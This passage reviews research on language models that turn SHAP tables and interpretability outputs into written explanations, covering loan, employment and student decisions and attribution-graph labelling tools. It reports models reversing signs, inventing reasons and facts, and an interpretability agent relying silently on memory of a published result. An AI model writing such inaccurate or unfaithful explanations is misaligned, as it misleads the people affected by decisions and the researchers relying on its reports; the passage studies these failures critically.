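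A third set of prompts could present the same inputs in a paragraph, with and without the weights, to test whether the table format matters. *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025) made a similar comparison for question answering by turning parts of tables into prose. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 42% and 46% whichever parts the researchers converted, but this is weak evidence about emphasis. In the loan experiment, default salience would probably be easiest to detect between the inputs with contributions of +0.07 and +0.05, because their weights give little basis for emphasizing one over the other.

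## When the model's expectations override the evidence

A synthesis model does little harm by favouring one of two inputs with nearly equal weights, but it does more when its general knowledge leads it to contradict a clear entry in the table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested how often this happens by giving synthesis models tables that made no sense.

### Tables that defy common sense

They started with the SHAP tables for 60 predictions about football awards, loans and students' results. In each table they left the sizes of the four contributions in place, reversed the order of the inputs beside them and gave every input the opposite sign. Here is the same operation on the invented loan applicant:

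| Place | Original table | Altered table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan length (long): +0.24 | Savings (small): −0.24 |
| 2 | Account balance (low): +0.07 | Credit history (no missed payments): +0.07 |
| 3 | Credit history (no missed payments): −0.06 | Account balance (low): −0.06 |
| 4 | Savings (small): +0.05 | Loan length (long): −0.05 |

In the altered table, small savings are the strongest point in the applicant's favour, and a clean repayment record is a reason for refusal. A faithful narrative would report both.

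Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues then compared the narratives with the original tables, which the synthesis models had never seen. If a model had followed the altered tables perfectly, none of its signs would have matched the originals. Ordinary mistakes would make no more than about 4% of signs match, because the models got at most 4% wrong when the tables were normal. Between 15% and 31% of the signs actually matched.

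| Synthesis model | Wrong signs with normal tables | Signs changed back with altered tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1–2% | 29–31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1–2% | 24–27% |
| Mistral Large | 0–2% | 15–18% |

The models rarely restored the original order. Across four runs, only 1% to 6% of their ranks matched it. This makes sense if the corrections came from general knowledge. Someone who knows football would know that goals help a team, but not whether goals counted for more than fouls in a particular prediction.

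The increase in the number of errors is better evidence that the models' expectations overrode the tables than the direction of the errors is. In the student data, the models most often changed the sign for past class failures, where the altered tables implied that failing classes had helped or that never failing one had hurt. These changes match common sense, but so would almost any sign error in a fully reversed table, because an input's sign depends largely on whether its value is above or below average.

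The altered tables also clashed with the prediction, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same. A prompt might give a predicted risk of 60% and then list contributions that mostly lowered it. The model may have changed some signs to make the table consistent with the prediction rather than with its expectations about loans.

Real tables also contain surprises, though fewer. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens describe a student whose lack of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing, but the narrative presented it as a disadvantage. Revision usually fixed such errors, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 one narrative still had one after two rounds, even though the feedback spelled out the correction. The agent that commented on the text's flow could also cause these errors, because it sometimes suggested reversing an input's influence to match common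 sense.

### Learned knowledge against supplied evidence

Researchers use the term context-memory conflict for a disagreement between what a language model learned in training and what its prompt contains. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a prompt stating that the capital of France is London, followed by a factual question. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from two other kinds of knowledge conflict, in which documents in the prompt contradict each other or the model's own knowledge is inconsistent.

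Early studies found that models often kept to memorized facts, while later ones found that models would follow a convincing document. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, attribute part of this disagreement to the task. For each belief that a model held consistently, they prepared passages that agreed with it, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One model, for example, thought a boulder had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradiction attributed the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one to a dance party. The models then received the same passages in several tasks.

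Contradictions between the passage and the model's beliefs did hardly any harm when the model only had to copy a sentence, but they did a lot when it had to answer a question from the passage alone. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its beliefs, although it was instructed to ignore those beliefs. The passage also affected the answers when GPT-5.2 was told to ignore it and use its own knowledge. The model was then right 89.2% of the time when the passage matched its beliefs, 71.8% when the passage was absurd and only 33.7% when the passage was wrong but plausible.

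Writing a narrative combines both kinds of task. Repeating that credit history contributed +0.07 is close to copying, but the synthesis model must also explain why a clean repayment record would raise the risk, when its training offers many more reasons for the opposite. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues requested such a reason for every input in their prompt. If this account is right, models should change fewer signs when they aren't asked for reasons, which would be easy to test.

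The same conflict can affect a model that checks the text. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache and an answer that accurately repeated this advice. GPT-4o had to judge only whether the answer matched the reference answer, which was that you can treat a toothache at home, but it marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, its agreement with a human annotator was 0.79 (Cohen's kappa), compared with 0.90 between human annotators.

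This matters for the altered-table experiment because GPT-4o was also the extraction model. It might have read that goals had lowered a team's chances and recorded that they had raised them, so some of the 15% to 31% could come from its own corrections during extraction. The earlier test with shuffled tables doesn't rule this out, because one mismatch was enough to flag a narrative.

### Four hundred refusals

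Van den Bulck and colleagues provide better evidence about ordinary use because they left the SHAP tables unaltered. They trained a random forest on each of four datasets and used a threshold to turn the predictions into decisions.

| People | Decision | Predicted risk that triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants | Refuse the loan | 25% risk of bad credit |
| Employees of Saudi companies | Refuse a promotion | 40% risk of leaving |
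| Portuguese secondary-school students | Require remedial classes | 10% risk of failing the final year |
| Law-school applicants | Refuse admission | 50% risk of failing the bar exam |

They sampled 100 people with an unfavourable decision from each dataset and had five language models explain each decision. The random forests had not used protected attributes such as sex, age, race or health, and the researchers stated this in the prompt. They tested three versions of the prompt. One disclosed the person's true attributes, another withheld them, and a third changed a single attribute, such as labelling a woman "male", and left everything else the same. These three conditions allow five comparisons.

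| Comparison | Narratives compared | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Two social groups, attributes disclosed | The groups receive different explanations |
| Indirect | Two social groups, attributes withheld | Other inputs cause a difference |
| Disclosure | One group, attributes disclosed or withheld | Seeing the attribute changes the text |
| Direct | The same people, true or changed attribute | The value of the attribute changes the text |
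| Value | People from different groups with the same label | Other inputs matter even when the label is the same |

With the true attributes disclosed, the models achieved these average accuracies across the four datasets:

| Synthesis model | Values | Signs | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
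| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Nearly all the remaining errors of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, seem to be in the order of the inputs, partly because a swap counts as two rank errors. Each narrative covers three main inputs, so if all the rank errors were swaps, about 11 narratives in 100 contained one. The model also gave an input the wrong sign, or direction, about 4 times per 100 narratives. Order errors would then be nearly three times as common as sign errors, although the percentages differ by a factor of more than five.

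Some of those swaps were probably harmless near-ties, but they were avoidable. Given the same sorted tables for the German loans, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 84% of ranks right and GPT-4.1 got 93%.

### Counterevidence presented as a reason for refusal

In 86% of the sign errors, the table listed an input as favourable to the person, but the narrative presented it as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a plausible falsehood because it sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values.

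The average accuracies understate this problem because they include the inputs that did count against the applicant, which are easy to get right. The small models described between 51% and 59% of the favourable inputs as counting against the applicant, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In the German data, three values caused 43% of the sign errors: having no current account, having no known savings and having a "critical" credit history. All three sound bad, but they had lowered the predicted risk. GPT-4o-mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. The applicant with the 48-month loan had a "critical" history. Using the comparison figures in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for this odd entry without changing it and wrote that over 40% of approved borrowers had the same label.

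Models also made up reasons when the table contained none. For a third of the Portuguese students, all three main inputs had pushed the prediction towards passing. They could still be required to take remedial classes because a 10% risk of failing was enough. An honest narrative would have to explain that. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large instead described strengths as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

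GPT-4o-mini sometimes changed the facts. Some Saudi employees had received job offers from other companies, but it wrote that they "had limited external offers" and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role. It had replaced the employee's own value with the most common value among those who were promoted, and then explained that value instead. It also treated health as a cause when the prompt disclosed students' health. It mentioned health to 28% of the students in poor health and 2% of those in good health, and in nearly half of these mentions it wrote that health affected the outcome, which the prompt had ruled out.

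These are sign errors, wrong values and invented facts rather than emphasis errors.

### True statements with misplaced emphasis

The same expectations can also distort a narrative without making any statement false. GPT-4o-mini tended to present the state of an applicant's current account as the main reason for refusing a loan, regardless of where it ranked in the SHAP table. If the narrative gives the correct balance and direction of effect, only the emphasis is wrong. Lenders do care about bank balances, so a reader would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

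Van den Bulck and colleagues write as if GPT-4o-mini put the account first regardless of the table, but by their own figures this was only a tendency. The account was the top input for 38% of the women, and the narratives identified the top input correctly for 65% of them, so GPT-4o-mini must have put something else first in many cases.

Expectations can also affect which inputs a narrative mentions. All five models could mention secondary inputs, meaning those outside the top three, and they did so more often when the value was flattering. In the law-school data, narratives mentioned an undergraduate grade average in 45% of cases when it was above the average for admitted applicants and in 25% when it was below. The synthesis model had no SHAP values for secondary inputs, so a mention reflects how good the value sounds, not how much it affected the prediction. Praise for good grades may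 be welcome in a letter of refusal, but it could mislead if it is worded as a claim about the prediction ("your grades helped your application") rather than a comment on the applicant ("your grades are a real strength").

Tone changed when the prompt disclosed certain attributes. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than girls in the student data, and when the researchers relabelled the girls as boys, their average tone score fell from 0.44 to 0.36. Mistral Large's score for younger students fell from 0.42 to 0.29 when the prompt included their age. A score of 0.44 means that 72% of the words with a positive or negative meaning are positive, and 0.36 means 68%, so the drop after relabelling amounts to one in 25 of these words. A single reader would hardly notice the difference, but it would still be wrong for a school to send slightly less positive letters to boys because of an attribute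 that played no part in the prediction.

### Who bears the errors

An error that doesn't depend on a person's social group can still affect one group more than others. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience lowered the predicted risk of leaving for everyone who had it. GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. Most of these errors were about women, because 53% of the women had this much experience and only 26% of the men did. The narratives gave the correct direction of the most important input for 37% of women and 70% of men.

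A similar gap appeared between age groups. The direction was correct for 34% of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% of those over 30. When the researchers relabelled the young employees as older, accuracy only fell from 34% to 32%. The gap remained when they compared these relabelled employees with people who really were over 30 (31% against 68%). GPT-4o-mini was not reacting to the employees' age, so hiding their ages would not have helped.

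The same problem made explanations less accurate for a few other groups. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified the most important input for 90% of male loan applicants but 65% of female ones, because the account was less often the most important input for women. Students in poor health were more likely than others to have three favourable main inputs, so they received more of the invented reasons. With the health label withheld, Ministral 14B got 56% of signs right for students in poor health and 75% for those in good health.

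Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 made too few mistakes for a pattern to appear, and neither was involved in any of the 19 group differences in accuracy that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They are also the most expensive of the five models. A small organization that can't afford them, or one that runs its own model to keep personal data private, may therefore give its applicants worse explanations.

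When the prompt disclosed race and gender, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes assured law-school applicants that these had "played no role in this decision". It did so for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants. Among Hispanic applicants, the rate was 60%. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white lowered their rate to 10%, so the race label caused the difference. The disclaimer may also be too strong, because the prompt stated only that the random forest had not used race, and other inputs can be related to race.

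A disclaimer takes up space, and the prompt allowed only 250 words. Narratives with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the secondary inputs, while those without one mentioned 23.6%. For non-white applicants, the share was 28.0% when the prompt left out the attributes and 14.7% when it included them. The law-school data had only three secondary inputs, so about four in ten of these applicants were told about one fewer input, though all of them were still told about the three main ones.

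The disclaimers can explain only part of this loss, though Van den Bulck and colleagues attribute it to them. Disclosure raised the share of narratives with a disclaimer from 8% to 38%. If each disclaimer lowered coverage by about 13 points, this 30-point increase accounts for only about 4 of the 13 points lost. Disclosing the attributes must also have changed the narratives in some other way.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most faithful model overall, accounts for 17 of the study's 34 group differences in coverage. But 15 of the 17 concern these disclaimers, because one sentence counts as a mention of race, a mention of gender and part of an overall share. Most of the study's comparisons split people into two groups, and the researchers did not ask any applicants how they understood the narratives.

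### When the surprising entry may be a mistake

We have so far treated any departure from the table as an error, but a surprising entry may reveal a fault in the credit model. In that case, a fluent narrative that repeats the entry and adds a plausible reason makes a bad decision seem justified. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) argues against using language models in this way. It points out that explanations have helped developers discover models that relied on spurious patterns, and cites a study in which language-model summaries of attributions sounded more plausible but were no more transparent. It proposes that the language model instead act as a devil's advocate and question the explanation.

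Language models may be quite good at finding flaws in prediction models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model that could only query clinical prediction models found planted flaws in 96% of blinded runs, and nearly always listed the planted flaw first. The 72 runs covered only 24 flawed models, and the three runs on each model agreed, so they provide less evidence than 72 independent runs would. A script written for the purpose also found nearly every flaw.

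The language model was much less successful at identifying unexpected relationships that were true of patients. Only about one in nine of the relationships it picked out held in later patients, although this was twice the rate for random pairs. Many surprising patterns in a prediction model may therefore be accidents of its training data.

This is a reason to distrust a surprising entry, but not to correct it silently. Suppose the credit model really does treat a clean repayment record as a risk. A narrative that reverses the sign would tell the applicant that the record had helped. Bank staff who read it would not learn of the fault, and the applicant would lose what may be the best argument for contesting the decision. The honest course is to report the entry and flag it:

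> The record with no missed payments slightly raised the predicted risk. This is unusual, and someone should check it before relying on this decision.

The flag's wording should leave open whether the credit model is wrong. The entry might result from a misleading label, such as "critical" for the credit histories that so many approved borrowers shared, or from the attribution method.

Models don't reliably flag such conflicts unprompted. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models documents that contradicted facts the models could demonstrably recall. In multiple-choice tests, only about a third of the answers mentioned a conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the answers users would see. When the models had to use similar documents for realistic tasks, such as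 drafting a leaflet, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The Saudi work-experience entry is closer to the most plausible claims. It is mildly surprising, and few readers would notice if a narrative got it wrong.

The models that noticed a conflict also tended to reject the document. Luo and colleagues regard this as the right response, and count it as a failure when a model flags a false claim but adopts it anyway. But a model writing a narrative about a SHAP table should flag the conflict and still follow the table, because the table is evidence about the credit model even when it is a poor guide to the world. Luo and colleagues used no system prompt, so it is still unknown how far instructions could teach a model to do both.

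## Explanations of what happens inside a language model

A SHAP table gives the synthesis model a short ranked list of inputs that an applicant would recognise. Tools for studying the inside of a language model can produce hundreds of unnamed internal parts, which someone has to prune, group and label before anyone can write about them. Each of these steps affects which parts seem important, and much of the emphasis is therefore set before the synthesis model starts writing.

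### How an attribution graph assigns importance

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build an attribution graph. A language model's neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a second network to imitate some of the model's layers using features, which are active less often and easier to interpret. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, for example. The largest version for a small 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. For any single prompt, the researchers add whatever the features fail to reproduce as "error nodes". The graph then gives the model's actual output, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

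The graph links the words of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next words. The weight of a link from a source *s* to a target *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a_s* is how active the source is and *w* is how strongly it acts on the target. A positive link promotes the target and a negative link inhibits it.

A standard test is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model can answer it by getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The word "Dallas" may then act on the answer mainly through the Texas features, so a fair measure of its importance has to include indirect paths. Ameisen and colleagues remove the signs from the link weights, scale the links into each node so that they add up to 1, and sum over paths of every length:

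$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Here *N* is the matrix of scaled link weights, *N*² covers the two-step paths, *I* is the identity matrix, and *B* contains the influence of every node on every other. In the invented graph below, the Texas feature gets all its input from the word "Dallas", and the other two features get all of theirs from the word "capital".

| Node | Direct link to "Austin" | Influence, signs removed | Influence, negative links set to zero |
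|---|---|---|---|
| The word "Dallas" | +2 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Texas feature | +4 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| The word "capital" | none | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Feature that promotes capital cities | +3 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Feature that inhibits southern capitals | −1 | 0.10 | 0 |

Unlike SHAP values, influences can count the same path more than once, and they have no sign. With the signs removed, the five influences add up to 1.8, because the path from "Dallas" through the Texas feature counts toward the influence of both. A writer therefore can't say that "Dallas" made up 60% of the decision. The missing sign also means that the inhibiting feature counts as though it had helped to produce the answer, and a writer who sees only the ranking can't tell that it is counterevidence. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative links to zero as an alternative, but then this feature has no influence and would be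 among the first removed when someone prunes the graph.

### Pruning, grouping and labelling

A full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Researchers prune it by keeping only the most influential nodes, enough to account for a chosen share of the total influence. Ameisen and colleagues report results for one prompt at four thresholds for this share. Completeness is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the graph's influence comes from nodes a reader can still see, rather than from error nodes or pruned ones.

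| Threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning is equivalent to keeping the top few rows of a SHAP table. If a synthesis model receives the 27 nodes without the completeness score, readers can't learn from its explanation how much is missing. Influence is at least a reasonable basis for pruning, because when the researchers switched features off, the effect on other features correlated well with influence (0.72).

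Even before pruning, the graph leaves out part of the model's computation. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model moves information from one word to another, and the graph shows which information moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to the text after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. A narrative could therefore preserve every weight in this graph and still omit the main part of the explanation.

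The next step is to combine features into supernodes. In a prompt about an invented organisation whose acronym ends in DAG, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. They say that the right grouping depends on "the claim we are making about the mechanism". This is sensible when a person is arguing for a claim that others can dispute, but it means the evidence already reflects the claim it is meant to support. Grouping also changes the ranking. Three features with an influence of 0.1 each rank below a feature with 0.2 when they are separate, but above it when they are grouped.

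The simplified diagrams also leave out parts that Ameisen and colleagues call "boring" but necessary, such as features that recognise a maths problem. This omission might matter to a reader who wants to know what the answer depended on, but not to one who wants to know what the model registered as unusual about a prompt.

Feature labels can also mislead. The researchers at first labeled one feature as being for sums that end in 5, because a 5 usually followed in the examples they looked at. It was actually for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The researchers noticed such mistakes because they could check arithmetic features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but most subjects have no such complete list of cases.

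### ADAG: automating the whole process

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the steps from graph to label. They use the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as features, and keep those whose contribution exceeds 0.5% of the combined score of the five likeliest next words. The system then works as follows:

1. It gives each neuron an attribution profile with two parts: how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity, and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next word.
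2. It clusters neurons with similar profiles into supernodes.
3. An explainer, which is a language model, reads a supernode's average profile and proposes descriptions of what activates the group and what the group promotes or suppresses.
4. A simulator, also a language model, reads a description without seeing the profile and tries to predict the profile's numbers. The correlation between the predicted and actual numbers is the description's score, and the system keeps the best description of each kind.
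5. Another language model merges the two descriptions into a label of one to three words.

The clustering step handles counterevidence well. For two neurons on one prompt, let *a* be the similarity of their input profiles and *b* the similarity of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. Their overall similarity is the harmonic mean

$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

and the system averages this over all prompts where both neurons appear. If two neurons respond to the same words (*a* = 0.9) but push the answer in opposite directions (*b* = 0), an ordinary mean would be 0.45, while the harmonic mean is 0. The two neurons therefore tend to end up in different groups. With 64 groups, the share of pairs within a group that had completely opposite effects was 0.0%, compared with 22.5% for the worst of the standard methods. The researchers chose the number of groups by hand, however, and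 a smaller number would force more neurons to share a label.

The explaining step removes information about how much each group matters. The system rescales every group's effects on the next word so that the largest is 10 or −10, so a group that determines the answer and one that barely affects it appear equally strong in the explainer's input. The score is a correlation, which doesn't change when every number in a profile is divided by ten, so a description can get a perfect score even when its group hardly matters.

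Arora and colleagues tested the descriptions on eight supernodes that people had already assembled for the Dallas question. An expert also wrote descriptions from the same examples given to the explainer, and the simulator scored both sets.

| Description of | Expert's mean score | Explainer's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| What activates the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| What the group promotes or suppresses | 0.65 | 0.81 |

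On average, the explainer did as well as the expert on inputs and clearly better on outputs, where it won on seven of the eight groups and tied on the other. But the comparison favours the explainer, because the researchers kept the highest-scoring of its 20 attempts at each description. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and simulated the neurons, and a model may well interpret its own phrasing best. There was also only one expert. On inputs, the explainer scored lower than the expert (0.44 against 0.67) on the group closest to the answer, which promotes the word "Austin".

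None of these scores applies to the merged labels that a reader sees in the graph. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote those labels from a prompt that asked for "distinctive" labels and told it to differentiate between groups. Such a label describes what sets a group apart from the others, which may not be what the group mostly does. Arora and colleagues print two sets of labels for what appear to be the same 64 groups. Group 0 is "western state capitals" in one set and "Montana capitals" in the other. Group 59 is "not[southern capitals]" in one and "not[major capitals]" in the other, where "not" marks a group that suppresses something. Both versions may fit the data, but a synthesis model would write about geography if given the first label for Group 59 and about size if given the second.

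The researchers also switched off the groups one at a time. Llama normally answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, and without the group for the first word of a capital city, it answered "Texas" instead. But for 22 of the 25 groups they tested on this question, including those labelled "Hawaii Hilo" and "Las Vegas Nevada", switching off the group changed the probability of "Austin" by less than three percentage points. A narrative that gave each label a sentence would make the same mistake as narrative C, which called every reason for the loan decision a major factor.

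### When a language model does the grouping

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried a simpler method on another small model, Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature based on five pieces of text that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses. It then uses these descriptions to group the 50 most influential features into named supernodes. Next, working in batches of 50, it assigns each remaining feature to an existing supernode, a new one or none. Finally, it merges equivalent supernodes and drops irrelevant ones.

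The first 50 features largely determine the groups. On 15 graphs that people had also annotated, the method put about 27 features into 7.1 groups on average when it stopped after the first 50. When it went through all of them, it grouped 208 features but ended with only 8.3 groups. Starting with the most influential features is a good rule, because any group based on them is likely to matter. But a mechanism made up of many weak features may never get its own group. The instructions make new groups rare after the first batch, and the final pass removed almost three groups per graph.

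Patel and colleagues found these supernodes at least as easy to interpret as the human ones. In one test, a language model read a supernode's description and had to pick out the one feature in ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups and 93.4% for the full automatic version. However, the nine wrong options came from features that the annotator, whether human or automatic, had left ungrouped. The full version had grouped every feature that seemed relevant, so its leftovers were probably easier to rule out. When the method covered only the top 50 features, which made groups about the same size as the human ones, the model succeeded 80.8% of the time.

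In 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas. It missed the step in two questions, and in the remaining one the pruned graph contained no feature for that step. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer and amplifying them raised it, so they take part in the computation.

This shows that the intermediate step exists, but not how much the answer depends on it. A review of attribution graphs by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five research organisations, reports that Gemma-2-2B uses the path through Texas alongside "shortcut" paths straight from Dallas to Austin. The annotator sees descriptions of features, but not the links between them or the layer and word where each is active, so it can't tell how much each route contributes. A writer who receives boxes labelled "Dallas", "Texas"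 and "Austin" will almost certainly describe three steps, because that is how a person would reason, and leave out the shortcut.

Another limit appears in arithmetic, where Patel and colleagues report that the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59, one path works out the final digit while others estimate the size of the sum, and the paths combine to give 95. If every feature has a label such as "numbers" or "addition", nobody can recover this structure from the labels, however carefully the synthesis model writes.

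Researchers can also use automation to choose which graphs people read about. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each was. They read the ten rated highest and present two. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", which suggests that it was already preparing to name a river. This is a good way to find hypotheses, which is all they claim for it, but a collection of explanations chosen this way would give readers a poor idea of what the model usually does.

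### ELIA: three tools in plain language

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that analyses the language model OLMo-2 with three tools. Attribution analysis scores how much each word of the prompt influences each word of the output. Function vector analysis measures how similar the model's internal state is to its state on known types of task, such as naming a country's capital. Circuit tracing produces a graph of features. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that can read images, receives each chart with a short summary of the data and writes an explanation in full prose.

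The system then checks the prose. Qwen splits its own text into claims, code checks the numerical claims against the data, and Qwen judges whether the more abstract claims are plausible. The pass rate ranged from 86.8% to 100% across ten kinds of explanation, and 628 of 667 claims passed overall. Attribution explanations had the lowest pass rates, at 87% to 92%. Circuit explanations had pass rates of 96% to 98%, although the text of the paper describes them as "uniformly perfect".

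Like other fact-checking, this check hardly tests emphasis. In one of Qwen's explanations, a full stop with an average score of 0.17 "stands out" and has a "critical role", while the word "The", with 0.16, "played a significant part". This wording suggests a gap between two nearly equal scores. The checker approved both claims because each score was above its threshold, 0.12 for the stronger wording and 0.08 for the weaker. But 0.16 is also above 0.12, so the checker would have approved an explanation that called "The" critical and the full stop significant.

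The plausibility checks have a different weakness. Qwen accepted a claim about what the model's early layers do partly because it matched a "well-established general principle" about such layers. That principle supports the claim for language models in general, but it would have supported it equally if this graph had shown something else. Qwen also wrote the labels of the features in the graph, so when code confirms that a phrase in the narrative matches a label, it is comparing two things Qwen wrote.

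Eidt and Feldhus also tested ELIA on 18 computer science students, who answered three multiple-choice questions about each tool. Those with the least experience of language models averaged 95%, those in the middle 98%, and the most experienced 100%. The researchers found no significant correlation between experience and score, and concluded that ELIA lowered the barriers to understanding.

The study can't show that the prose did this, because everyone had the explanations and no group saw only the charts. The questions may have been easy, since even the novices missed fewer than one in nine. The students could also explore interactive charts, and they often relied on the person running the session for context. The lack of a significant correlation between experience and scores is weak evidence too. The correlation was 0.30, and with 18 people it would need to reach about 0.47 to be significant.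 Nearly everyone also got nearly everything right, which left little variation for experience to explain.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

ELIA runs a fixed set of analyses. An interpretability agent, by contrast, is a language model that decides which experiments to run on another model and then explains the results, so its choices affect what evidence exists. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuits that researchers had already analysed. A circuit is a set of model components that together perform a task. One of the six circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

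For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, tested them with experiments and revised them, making 14 tool calls on average. GPT-5 then judged which of the published descriptions the agent's conclusion matched. The agent came fairly close to the human experts on many components, but a simpler system that answered in one step from a fixed set of results did about as well.

One reason for caution is that the agent may not have needed the experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit in the Mary and John example, it listed the components and their functions from memory. The problem was easy to overlook because Claude hadn't mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. For another circuit, Claude could guess much of the published account without seeing any experimental results.

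To find out how much the experimental results mattered, the researchers mixed them with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so memory can't account for the whole performance. Below that level, Claude may have been remembering the answer or may have found the pattern despite the noise. A narrative's emphasis could therefore come from a famous paper rather than from the evidence given to the model, and agreement with that paper would make the narrative look faithful.

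The published descriptions aren't always right either. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head (a component that moves information between words) a "previous-token" head, meaning that it reads from the word just before. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label describes a real tendency but not how often it holds. An agent that accurately reported the weaker pattern could lose marks.

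These tests don't require an explanation to show what is important. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a larger benchmark with 84 circuits, where an agent must assign each component a role, note what it does and describe the overall task. An agent could do all three perfectly without indicating which component mattered most.

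### Tools without a common scale

Suppose a synthesis model receives results from two tools about the Dallas question. One gives each word of the prompt an attribution score. The other switches off groups of features and measures how much the probability of "Austin" falls. The numbers below are invented.

| Finding | Score | Divided by the tool's highest score | Divided by the tool's total |
|---|---|---|---|
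| The word "Dallas" | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The word "capital" | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| The word "state" | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Texas features | 40 points | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Features that promote capital cities | 24 points | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The evidence gives a clear ranking within each tool but none across tools, because an attribution score and a fall in probability measure different things. Dividing each tool's results by their highest value ranks the word "capital" above the features that promote capital cities, while dividing them by their total reverses the order. The evidence gives no reason to prefer either method. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) makes a related point about AI systems with several components, whose separate explanations exist in different "representational spaces" and need some means of translation.

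A written explanation still has to put the findings in some order. When the synthesis model writes "above all, the model relied on its knowledge of Texas", it ranks findings from different tools against each other without stating how it weighted them, and probably without calculating any weights. Rank accuracy can't detect a mistake in this ranking because there is no correct ranking across tools to compare it with. One can still check the order of findings within each tool, but a narrative could pass both checks while giving one tool's findings nearly all the space.

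The findings may also overlap. The word "Dallas" probably matters largely because it activates the Texas features, so these two top-ranked findings describe much the same thing. A narrative that presents them as independent reasons counts one mechanism twice. SHAP avoids such double counting for the inputs of a single prediction by dividing joint effects among them, but no such rule covers the results of different tools.

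The order in which findings are presented can even suggest a sequence of events. Eidt and Feldhus illustrate ELIA with the prompt "The capital of France is". They report that attribution highlights the word "France", that function vectors place the prompt among tasks about country capitals, and that circuit tracing "reveals the mechanism" from the early layers to the late ones. The function vectors come from the model's last layer, so the second finding concerns the end of the computation and the third goes back to the beginning. Because the findings read smoothly as three stages of an explanation, a careless reader could assume that the computation happened in that order.

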